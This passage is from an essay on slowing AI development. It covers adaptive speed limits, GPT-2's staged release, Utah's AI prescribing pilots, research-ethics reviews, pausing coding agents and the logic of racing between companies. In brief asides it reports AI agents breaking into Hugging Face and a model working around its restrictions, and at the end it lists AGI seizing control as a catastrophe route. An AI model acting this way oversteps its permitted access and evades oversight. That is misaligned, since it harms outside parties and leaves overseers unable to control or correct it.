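A regulator could correct this with a tax if it knew what the firm had learned and how much harm the firm would bear, but it usually knows neither. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on how far the firm can scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the ceiling at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, and moves the ceiling as evidence comes in. Under the ceiling, the firm can do as it likes and pays nothing.

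The paper's first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the ceiling, whatever the firm learns privately and however lopsided its interests. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than steer the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the ceiling. A firm that worries less about harm than society does will hold back only when the evidence is bad enough that society would want it to, so its private knowledge can't make the outcome worse than the guarantee.

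The second theorem is that, of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later have reason to replace them with something better. A firm that foresaw this could scale up or hold back just to influence the next rule.

The theorems need some strong assumptions:

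- The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The regulator can see how far the firm has scaled the technology and can enforce the ceiling.
- The regulator knows what society would gain or lose at each level, though not whether the technology is good or bad.
- The regulator judges rules by their worst case, so another rule might do better on average.
- For the second theorem, the technology has a finite number of levels.

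The model also has only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it while it obeys the limit. This leaves out much of what worries AI companies about slowing down. The regulator has no reason of its own to abandon the rule, but the theorem doesn't cover pressure from a president who wants the limit raised.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show how to include in their analysis research that makes a bad technology good over time, provided this is harder once the technology has reached a large scale. That gives one answer to Amodei's question about what anyone would do with extra time. Researchers might reduce the danger even if they learned nothing new about it.

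In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 pause letter was premature, because the more powerful systems that followed did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. Amodei agrees with them about 2023, but by September he had decided that it was time to slow down. Their theorems don't settle whether he was right, since the two economists leave open where the limits should be and who should decide. They argue for a kind of rule. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on superintelligence, which would loosen as developers demonstrated enough safeguards, are close to it. A fixed 60-day wait is less like it, because unless an agency extends the wait, it lasts equally long whether the first week's tests are reassuring or alarming.

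### What OpenAI learned from releasing GPT-2 slowly

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an unusually well documented attempt to learn in stages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted four ways people might misuse such models: generating misleading news, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions that February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, it shared the bigger versions privately with outside researchers.

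Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the next, OpenAI became more willing to release it. A group at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and so showed that extremists could do the same.

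OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but judged that this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Suppose the detector also correctly identified 95% of human writing, and the model wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts. It would catch 95 of those, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote. People would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts.

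When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although some people had discussed using the model for spam. This was only mildly reassuring, because the public had been using weaker versions and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Most of what the company learned in the nine months before this release came from studies that needed time and access to the model, but not a public release. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence for giving researchers early access than for waiting or releasing widely.

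The delay could also work only for a limited time, because other people could build the same model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes several researchers who reproduced GPT-2 wholly or partly during 2019. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects that withholding the model encouraged people to copy it. By his rough and deliberately generous estimates, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later.

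Clark had another reason for the slow release. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others published larger models, to provide one complete case to learn from. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but doubted that it had warranted "all the fanfare".

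### How well early predictions held up

Five years after the announcement, Clark (2024) checked its predictions in *Import AI 375*. All four kinds of misuse had happened, but mostly later than OpenAI had expected and with much better models. He thought the effects had also been less serious than expected so far. OpenAI hadn't listed what was probably the most disruptive use, producing low-grade text to make money online.

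Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong partly by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few criminals have a frontier company's skills, and misuse became common only when anyone could type a request into a simple website. He also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support its warnings. It compared synthetic news articles with real ones, for instance, but didn't test impersonation.

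OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the next model, is better evidence for learning by doing. When the company began giving outside developers access in June 2020, it had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and malicious code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes stopping hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles. When it tried longer answers with a few customers, it found the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

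More laboratory work might never have revealed what GPT-3's users wanted, and OpenAI concluded that use had taught it far more than research alone could have. But OpenAI didn't have to give the model to everyone to learn this. GPT-3 began as a private trial, and OpenAI tested longer answers with only a small number of customers.

By 2026, the original list of predicted misuses looked more accurate than it had to Clark. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and more like a native speaker's. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts that posed as law firms and American officials, and accounts behind a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. These cases, which OpenAI caught on its own service, confirm that the misuses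 exist but can't show how much harm AI added to what scammers and propagandists were already doing.

Older predictions concern AI systems acting against people's wishes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a writer on the forum LessWrong shared a colleague's attempt to grade what people had written about the danger before 2015. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) includes verdicts on a paper that Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Both were rated mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the kind of technology. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's Claude models wrote the assessments and nobody had vetted them. It is also easy to find old warnings that fit an event after it has happened. A proper study would collect the predictions first, including the forgotten ones, and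 then check them all.

Researchers have studied warnings more systematically in health and environmental policy. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists hadn't yet settled the question. Because the study covered only alleged false alarms, it can't show what share of all warnings prove correct, but it suggests that complaints about needless precaution are often mistaken.

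The record for AI is thin but consistent. People who understood the technology were fairly good at naming kinds of harm and poor at predicting when they would happen, how serious they would be and who would cause them. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to test and monitor, but they are a poor basis for a rule that takes effect on a fixed date, which supports Koh and Sanguanmoo's idea of moving the limit as evidence arrives. Clark similarly became more sceptical of policies designed for one future, but still wants governments to measure what AI systems can do and how society uses them.

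### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 is an example of learning in stages. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

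The first stage is cleverly designed, because the system makes decisions about real patients but a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. This lets Utah learn from actual use while avoiding much of the harm it might cause. The state has also started with a fairly safe kind of prescribing. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

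As in drug trials, there are enough patients to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a particular error doesn't occur in 100 patients, doctors can rule out only rates above about 3%. With 500 patients, they can rule out only rates above about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 2,000 has only about a 22% chance of appearing among the first 500. It would probably first occur when doctors were checking only a sample, so they might miss it.

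Both thresholds also count patients, but some problems take time to appear. Acne treatments often need six to eight weeks to work. If 500 people signed up in the first two weeks, doctors could judge whether the prescriptions looked sensible, but few patients would know whether the treatment had worked. On Koh and Sanguanmoo's chart, the pilot would have moved far up but hardly to the right. Requiring a minimum number of weeks at each stage, as well as a number of patients, would fix this with few drawbacks.

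An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, since a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

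The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its pilots as controlled 12-month tests to inform later policy, and stresses that the state isn't endorsing the products. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). A staged trial can show how often a system makes mistakes, but people still have to agree on how many are acceptable and who should decide.

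### Keeping decisions easy to reverse

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma. He preferred decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, which also meant avoiding technologies that tie up vast sums or that everything else comes to depend on.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the technology, if dangerous, does harm of 50 a year until the company withdraws it. If the company releases it to everyone now and discovers any danger within a year, the release is worth 18 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. Waiting is worth only 9, even if it reveals whether the technology is dangerous. The company could therefore give up as much as 4 in benefits to make the harm reversible and still do no worse than by waiting.

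For an AI company, this might mean keeping a model's weights private and an older version ready to take over. A business that adopts AI could keep enough trained staff to do the work without it. Governments could help by keeping alternatives available. Gans worries that by the time a harm appears, the dominant kind of AI may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. He cites nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did. He would therefore fund research on several approaches, even if one dominates the market. Such research costs money for years and may never prove necessary, so companies in a hurry are unlikely to do much of it.

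Collingridge's remedy works badly when people can reverse the decision but not its effects, as with CFCs. It also requires someone to notice the harm in time. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools. If the models turn out to harm learning, it may be impossible to remove them, because teachers will have rewritten their courses and pupils will have come to rely on the models.

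Unlike the technologies in Collingridge's examples, such as the car, an AI system might interfere with attempts to withdraw it. Releasing a system and withdrawing it if something goes wrong therefore depends on the developer keeping control of it. OpenAI's long-running model worked around some of its restrictions before the company knew that it would.

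## Do practices that make researchers and developers stop and think work?

Someone still has to reconsider a reversible decision, and this is easiest before anyone depends on the result. Universities, conferences and software teams have tried several ways to make people stop and reconsider. Few studies compare projects that went through such a practice with similar projects that didn't, so it is hard to tell whether these practices change how projects turn out.

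### Tying grant money to a statement of risks

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that protect people who take part in studies. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project that trains a model on public data may have no participants, so the board may decline to review it.

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*. Researchers who apply for AI grants from a Stanford institute add a statement, usually a page or so, about the harm their project might do to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and how they will change the design to reduce it. The institute first picks, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors then read each of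 these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and the panel can ask the researchers for more. The institute pays out the money only after the review ends.

The part about design came from experience. In early statements, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

The ESR considered 41 proposals in its first year, 6 large and 35 small. The panel asked for a further response on all the large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

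One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that a tutor trained to keep pupils engaged would focus on those most likely to stay and neglect poorer pupils, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups and work with experts on fairness in education, which could change how the tutor is built. Another team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. That team promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper, but this mostly changes the papers rather than the technology.

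In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the ESR had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and the journal version of *Ethics and Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again.

The interviews give a lower figure. Of 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was thinking of rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five saw no effect on their design. The last thought the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already over. Bernstein and colleagues were evaluating their own programme without a comparison group, and a few of the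 researchers had applied partly because of the ESR, so the true effect could be even smaller than the interviews suggest.

The process takes little of the researchers' time. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad ways to use their technology, because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. The professors who read the proposals spend more time, and the funder has to allow for the delay. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. That is an average of about $420,000 each, so even several days' work per proposal would add little to the cost.

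The same submission describes a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that their tool could also help someone design poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the ESR for more help without being told to. The case is encouraging, but the submission gives no newer figure for how many projects changed.

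### Consequence scanning and pre-mortems

Software teams without a funder can use consequence scanning, a method developed by Doteveryone, a British think tank that closed in 2020. In a meeting, the team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a product or feature, then decides which it wants to encourage and which to reduce. It sorts the unwelcome ones into those it can act on, those it can only influence and those it should monitor. A team can do this in an afternoon and repeat it as the product changes.

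The evidence for consequence scanning comes mostly from organisations that chose to use it, such as the software company Salesforce. A team that volunteers for such a meeting probably cares about consequences already, so its experience can't show what the meeting added. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of toolkits for thinking through a technology's effects, which people have often assumed to work. None of the 20 computer scientists interviewed for the paper had used one.

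Psychologists have done more experiments on the pre-mortem, which Gary Klein popularised in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure on their own, then they take turns reading them out, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. This makes it easier to raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because finding problems is the task.

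Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which examined the explanations people came up with but didn't test whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people tend to be overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether a pre-mortem would have made the plan work better.

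The problems a pre-mortem finds also depend on what the team counts as failure. If Moltbook's builder had imagined the site had failed by June, he might have written that nobody visited it. He would have been more likely to think of the database if he had imagined the site was popular and a stranger had just published its users' private messages. A team that wants to find ways its project could harm other people should imagine that the project succeeds commercially and hurts someone.

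### Pausing a coding agent

When an AI agent writes the code, a developer also has to decide when to check its work. Reichel and colleagues propose deliberate pacing, which means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a real chance to oversee it. In their example, an agent chooses an outside software component, then writes the program and its tests around it. If the developer reviews only the finished work, rejecting the component may mean throwing away much of the rest. The agent could instead ask beforehand, when the choice is still easy to change, but the developer may not yet know enough to choose well.

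Some arithmetic shows when it makes sense to ask first. Let *p* be the chance that the developer would overrule the agent, *R* the hours needed to undo the decision later, and *c* the hours lost by pausing. Ignoring any benefit from seeing the finished work, a pause is worthwhile if

*p* × *R* > *c*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer would prefer a different database, switching later would take 8 hours, and pausing takes 30 minutes. The pause is worthwhile because it saves 48 minutes on average. But if a better agent can make the switch with an hour of the developer's time, the pause saves 6 minutes on average, so it is better to let the agent continue.

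As agents improve, developers have less reason to pause over decisions that more code can undo. They still have as much reason as ever to pause before an agent sends customers' records to another company or deletes the only copy of something, because more code can't reverse those actions. Pausing before every decision would be a mistake, because a developer who has to approve something every few minutes will probably stop reading the requests.

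As with a prototype, developers may also be less willing to reject a component once the program runs, so *p* would be lower when they review afterwards.

Reichel and colleagues published their proposal in November 2026 and haven't tested it. Of the 20 sources they reviewed, 8 were academic and 12 were things like blog posts. They found those 12 by searching for phrases such as "slow programming movement", which would mostly turn up work by people who already favour slowness. The review is therefore a good collection of reasons for slowing down, but it can't show how often slowing down helps. Even so, two of the sources say that companies in fast-changing markets sometimes need to develop quickly, and a study of community projects describes a conflict between responding to a crisis and taking time to earn people's trust.

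### Impact statements at publication

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, tried to prompt reflection at the end of projects by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad outcomes. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the statement didn't count towards the page limit and that the official guidance was brief. Researchers submitting papers were also unsure how anyone would assess what they wrote.

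The requirement produced 1,898 statements, which Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected in *AI Ethics Statements*. Nanayakkara and colleagues studied a sample of 300, which covered effects on matters such as privacy, jobs and the environment. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) summarizes this research, reporting that authors often opted out or wrote very little, and that many stressed benefits while avoiding risks. Do and colleagues add that authors rarely said who should prevent the harm, and those who did usually called on other people to act.

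In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which gives authors more guidance and can be adapted to different kinds of paper. That year it also accepted several papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. These decisions affected authors far more directly than the statement, which reviewers could ignore.

Reviewers at another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. ICLR makes rejected papers public, so researchers can find out what the authors did next. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They identified later versions of 446 and compared each with the original complaint.

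In 217 cases the authors made no visible change in response. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17%, changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer objected to. Some of these authors removed information that identified people, and others added safety tests or sought consent.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected the paper. Usually only one of the three to five original reviewers had raised the problem, and the next conference would assign new reviewers who might never notice it. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", though only three of the 25 authors they approached agreed to talk.

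The 17% could be too high, because some authors might have made the same changes without a flag, or too low, because the study leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. Nishi and colleagues couldn't match 1,411 of the flagged papers to a later version. If flags had led authors to abandon a tenth of these, or 141 projects, the share affected would rise from 76 of 446 to 217 of 587, or 37%. Nobody knows what the actual fraction is.

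### Why computer scientists rarely look ahead

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers at North American universities who worked on technology that the public might use. All thought it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. But none tried to anticipate them as a regular part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

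They gave several reasons. Many had never learned a method for doing it, and junior researchers relied on their supervisors to spot problems. Some assumed that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too far from real products to matter. One was surprised when a demonstration attracted more than a million attempts to make it misbehave. Several trusted the IRB to warn them about harm to society, which IRBs aren't supposed to consider.

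The researchers also felt pressure to publish. One said that people in academia try to publish as much as possible, as fast as possible, and another described wanting to keep going and get results. These interviews took place before AI agents could do much of the work, so AI tools can't have created the habit of rushing. They may well make it worse, since researchers can now get the next result sooner.

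Colleagues from other fields can notice things that computer scientists miss, and several interviewees wanted more such colleagues. But teams that include them have come to write a smaller share of the sentences about ethics or social problems in technical AI papers. Markus and colleagues trained a program to recognise these sentences and analysed about 102,000 papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of the sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

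Teams of computer scientists wrote a growing share of the field's text on social questions, although their share of the field itself didn't clearly grow. A typical paper by a team with social scientists still devoted 20.9% of its sentences to these questions, against 7.8% for one by computer scientists alone. The program can't judge quality, so it would count a thoughtful analysis of surveillance and a stock sentence about fairness in the same way. Markus and colleagues suggest that impact statements and similar rules may have contributed to the change. If so, part of it could be text that had no effect on the research.

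### Rules for papers that their authors may not understand

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. For STOC 2027, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names from the start, so that people submit finished work they are willing to defend. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

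Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the problem and the main ideas of the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. A paper with no video counts as withdrawn.

The rules haven't kept submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list showed 1,665, although some may have dropped out at the video deadline two weeks after submission. There might have been even more without the limit, and submissions to ICLR tripled in a year to 60,000. But a limit of five papers per author affects only very productive people, since 333 people working alone could have submitted all 1,665.

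The video is the more promising rule because it tests understanding directly. A researcher who has spent a year on a proof can record an explanation in a day, while someone who got the proof from an AI system that morning has to learn it first. The rule therefore restores some of the work that AI removed. Watching every video once would take reviewers roughly 700 hours, or about seven for each of the 99 committee members. The rule may also disadvantage people who are nervous on camera. And since AI can help prepare the slides, an author might give a decent talk without being able to answer a question about it. STOC calls the rules experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to judge them. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are surveying researchers until January about possible changes to their own review process (Rabani, Canetti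 and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*).

Conference rules can do little about the pressure to publish if employers keep counting papers. A group of theoretical computer scientists has therefore proposed new hiring guidelines, which Fortnow (2026) recommends in *How Will We Judge?*. A department would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. It would also test how well candidates understand their work, for example by having them explain it at a blackboard.

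Some European institutions already judge researchers on only a few papers. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that German and Dutch funders also judge applicants on a small number. She argues that this makes ambitious researchers care only about their best three. That seems plausible, but she gives no evidence that they work more carefully as a result.

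The limit alone might not slow anyone down. Suppose one researcher uses AI to produce 30 quick papers, another writes ten careful ones, and each has three excellent papers to submit. The first researcher then needs to study only those three before the interview. The limit is still better than counting papers, which would put the first researcher far ahead, but the proposal depends heavily on how hard the blackboard questions are.

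Neither the STOC rules nor the hiring proposal addresses whom a result might harm. They protect understanding, which was the Fields medallists' concern. But someone can have a good understanding of a method for breaking encryption without having thought about who will use it.

### Deciding not to build

Every practice discussed so far assumes that the project will probably go ahead. Sometimes the best result of an investigation is a decision to abandon the project, but these decisions are hard to study because an abandoned idea leaves no product or paper behind.

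Three of the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed had ended a project or dropped an idea because of its possible effects. One was starting a PhD when his supervisor turned down an idea that had harmful uses. That conversation took almost no effort, and it worked because the supervisor had the authority to say no before the student had done any work. A person working alone with a coding agent has no supervisor to turn down a harmful idea, and the agent will usually start building as soon as the person describes it.

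The ESR's panel can recommend against funding a project but didn't do so in its first year, so all of its effect came from improving projects, which is its main aim. It reviewed only 41 proposals, so its long-run refusal rate could still be as high as about 7%. Researchers may also have kept their most troubling ideas away from the panel. One interviewee complained that the ESR hadn't helped to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. A process designed to find ways for projects to go ahead will tend to leave that question to the researchers.

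One objection to giving up a project is that somebody else will do it. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular system for recognising objects in images. In February 2020 he said he had stopped computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Other researchers published a new version of YOLO two months later. Redmon kept his own work out of uses he objected to, but he doesn't seem to have slowed the technology much. Paul Berg's decision to postpone his virus experiment in 1971 achieved more, because other biologists came to share his worry and agreed to wait too. Someone who gives up an idea for ethical reasons will usually have more influence by telling others in the field why, unless the explanation would help people misuse the idea.

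Researchers currently get little credit for changing or cancelling a project after discovering a possible harm. Do and colleagues suggest that conferences accept reports on such projects. This would let others learn from the decision and give a student something to show for months of work. Conferences would need to check that each project was serious, or people would write up ideas they never intended to pursue.

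A developer could make the decision easier by writing down, before building anything, what would make them stop. For Moltbook, that might have been the lack of a reliable way to prevent agents from posting their owners' private information. The note takes five minutes to write and won't bind anyone, but it makes it harder to decide after the launch that the problem was acceptable all along.

### When reflection becomes paperwork

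Critics of these practices say that people will learn to write whatever the form requires and then carry on as before. The NeurIPS statements and the ICLR papers suggest that this often happens. Similarly, security researchers in *Ethics in Computer Security Research (2025)* said that institutional review boards were the most common reason they considered ethics but rarely made them think about it deeply, and many boards lacked the expertise to advise on technical projects.

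AI strengthens the objection that these practices can become a formality. A researcher can now have a chatbot write a convincing statement of risks in seconds instead of spending two hours imagining misuse with colleagues. Fortnow notes that many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-generated. A written statement is now weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the risks, so a practice that makes people answer questions in person should be harder to reduce to paperwork.

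The practices differ in when they happen and in who can insist on a change:

| Practice | When it happens | Who can insist on a change | Evidence that projects changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | Before the grant money arrives | A panel, with the funder's backing | 4 of 16 interviewees named a concrete change |
| Pausing an agent | Before a consequential decision | The developer | None yet |
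| NeurIPS 2020 statement | With the finished paper | Reviewers, who had little guidance | The studies looked at the statements, not the projects |
| ICLR ethics flag | After most of the work | Reviewers, until the decision | 76 of 446 later versions changed methods or procedures |
| STOC video | After submission | Reviewers | None yet |

The 58% for the ESR comes from what researchers said about their own projects, while Nishi and colleagues got the 17% for the ICLR flags by comparing the papers themselves. It is fairer to compare the 17% with the four of 16 ESR interviewees (25%) who could name a change. With so few interviews, that difference could easily be due to chance. The ICLR study also covered only papers that reviewers had flagged, whereas the ESR covered every project the institute wanted to fund, including many that raised little concern.

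The evidence on why timing matters is better. The ESR researcher who had finished collecting data couldn't act on the panel's advice, and most authors are in that position when they submit a paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before authors submit the full paper. This would help with data collection and experimental design, but less with problems nobody could foresee at that stage.

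Funding gets researchers to take part, but it can also encourage them to hide problems. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that funders usually ask about a project's benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention its harms. Stanford reduces this problem by judging a proposal's merit first. The institute already wants to fund the project when the panel reads about its risks, so a researcher who admits to a danger will normally have to plan for it rather than lose the grant.

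Outside reviewers contribute ideas, since the ESR's panel found new risks in about three quarters of the small proposals. Reviewers need to know the subject. One earth scientist was glad that the panel accepted a correction about how sea levels work and didn't insist on an answer for the sake of the form, while some ICLR authors dismissed their reviewers as having missed the point. Reviewers also need to keep some influence after the first conversation. ICLR's reviewers lose that influence when they reject a paper. The ESR plans to look at each project again in its annual report to the funder, and Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference confidentially about earlier flags.

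These features probably explain why some practices change more than the text, but the ESR has all of them, so its results can't show which ones matter. Stanford could learn more by randomly choosing which proposals get the panel's comments before work starts and which get them six months later. Independent readers would compare the two groups' designs just before the second group received its comments. Proposals that seriously worried the panel would need comments immediately. If 10% of projects would make a substantial change without the comments, 80 proposals in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 27%. The ESR has already reviewed that many proposals.

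Most of these practices don't reach someone building an application at home, who needs no grant and submits no paper. Companies that host and distribute applications have the influence most like that of funders and publishers, because the developer needs them to reach the public. Before an application first goes live, a host could ask whose information it will hold and what happens if a stranger reads it, and could check the database rules automatically. A developer might have an AI agent fill in the answers, but the database check would still work.

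## Can a company slow down while its competitors do not?

A frontier AI company could review its projects before starting them, make its agents pause, and drop its worst ideas, even if no funder or conference required it to. But these steps take time, which a competitor could use to release something first.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each can either test it thoroughly or rush. The table shows what each company gains, using invented numbers.

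| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B. They both rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

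Now suppose that accidents or liability reduce the payoff from rushing by 2. A company that rushes alone gets 2, and if both rush, each gets 0. Each company now does better by testing, whether the other tests (3 against 2) or rushes (1 against 0), so neither needs an agreement or a law to make testing the better choice. Any reduction above 1 would be enough, because rushing otherwise gains a company at most 1.

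People who disagree about whether a company can slow down alone are partly disagreeing about how much it loses by moving too fast. Only costs the company itself bears count. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face bore some of the harm. But OpenAI says the stricter security it has since introduced caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI would have borne some of that expense anyway if it had built the same safeguards earlier, so only the rest came from moving too fast.

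Companies also release models again and again, which gives them another reason to be careful. Suppose each company tests for as long as the other does, but rushes for ever once the other has rushed. A company that breaks the pattern gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to

*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*),

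which is more than 1 when *d* is above ½. Two patient companies could therefore go on testing without signing anything.

Mutual restraint works only if each company can tell whether the other has tested its models, which is hard to see from outside. The companies must also expect to compete again on similar terms. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead will care little about later rounds, so the belief that recursive self-improvement is near makes restraint harder to sustain.

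### The case for racing, and the case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a similar table for countries and set out the case for racing before they criticise it. The case has four assumptions:

- Someone could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors don't will be able to dominate them, probably by military means.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power.
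- Somebody else is already racing, or soon will be.

If all four are true, a democratic country that slows down for safety might hand lasting control of the world to an authoritarian one. That would be as hard to reverse as most of the harms that advocates of caution worry about.

Supporters of racing add that people would get AGI's benefits sooner. They also argue that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

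For a company, the best version of the argument is Anthropic's race to the top, in which the most careful developer stays in front. But several companies can each believe they are the most careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders who distrusted the companies then in the lead, and each added another competitor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the four assumptions for the sake of argument, and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interests. They list five ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe:

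- AGI with goals of its own takes control.
- A person or group uses obedient AGI to seize power.
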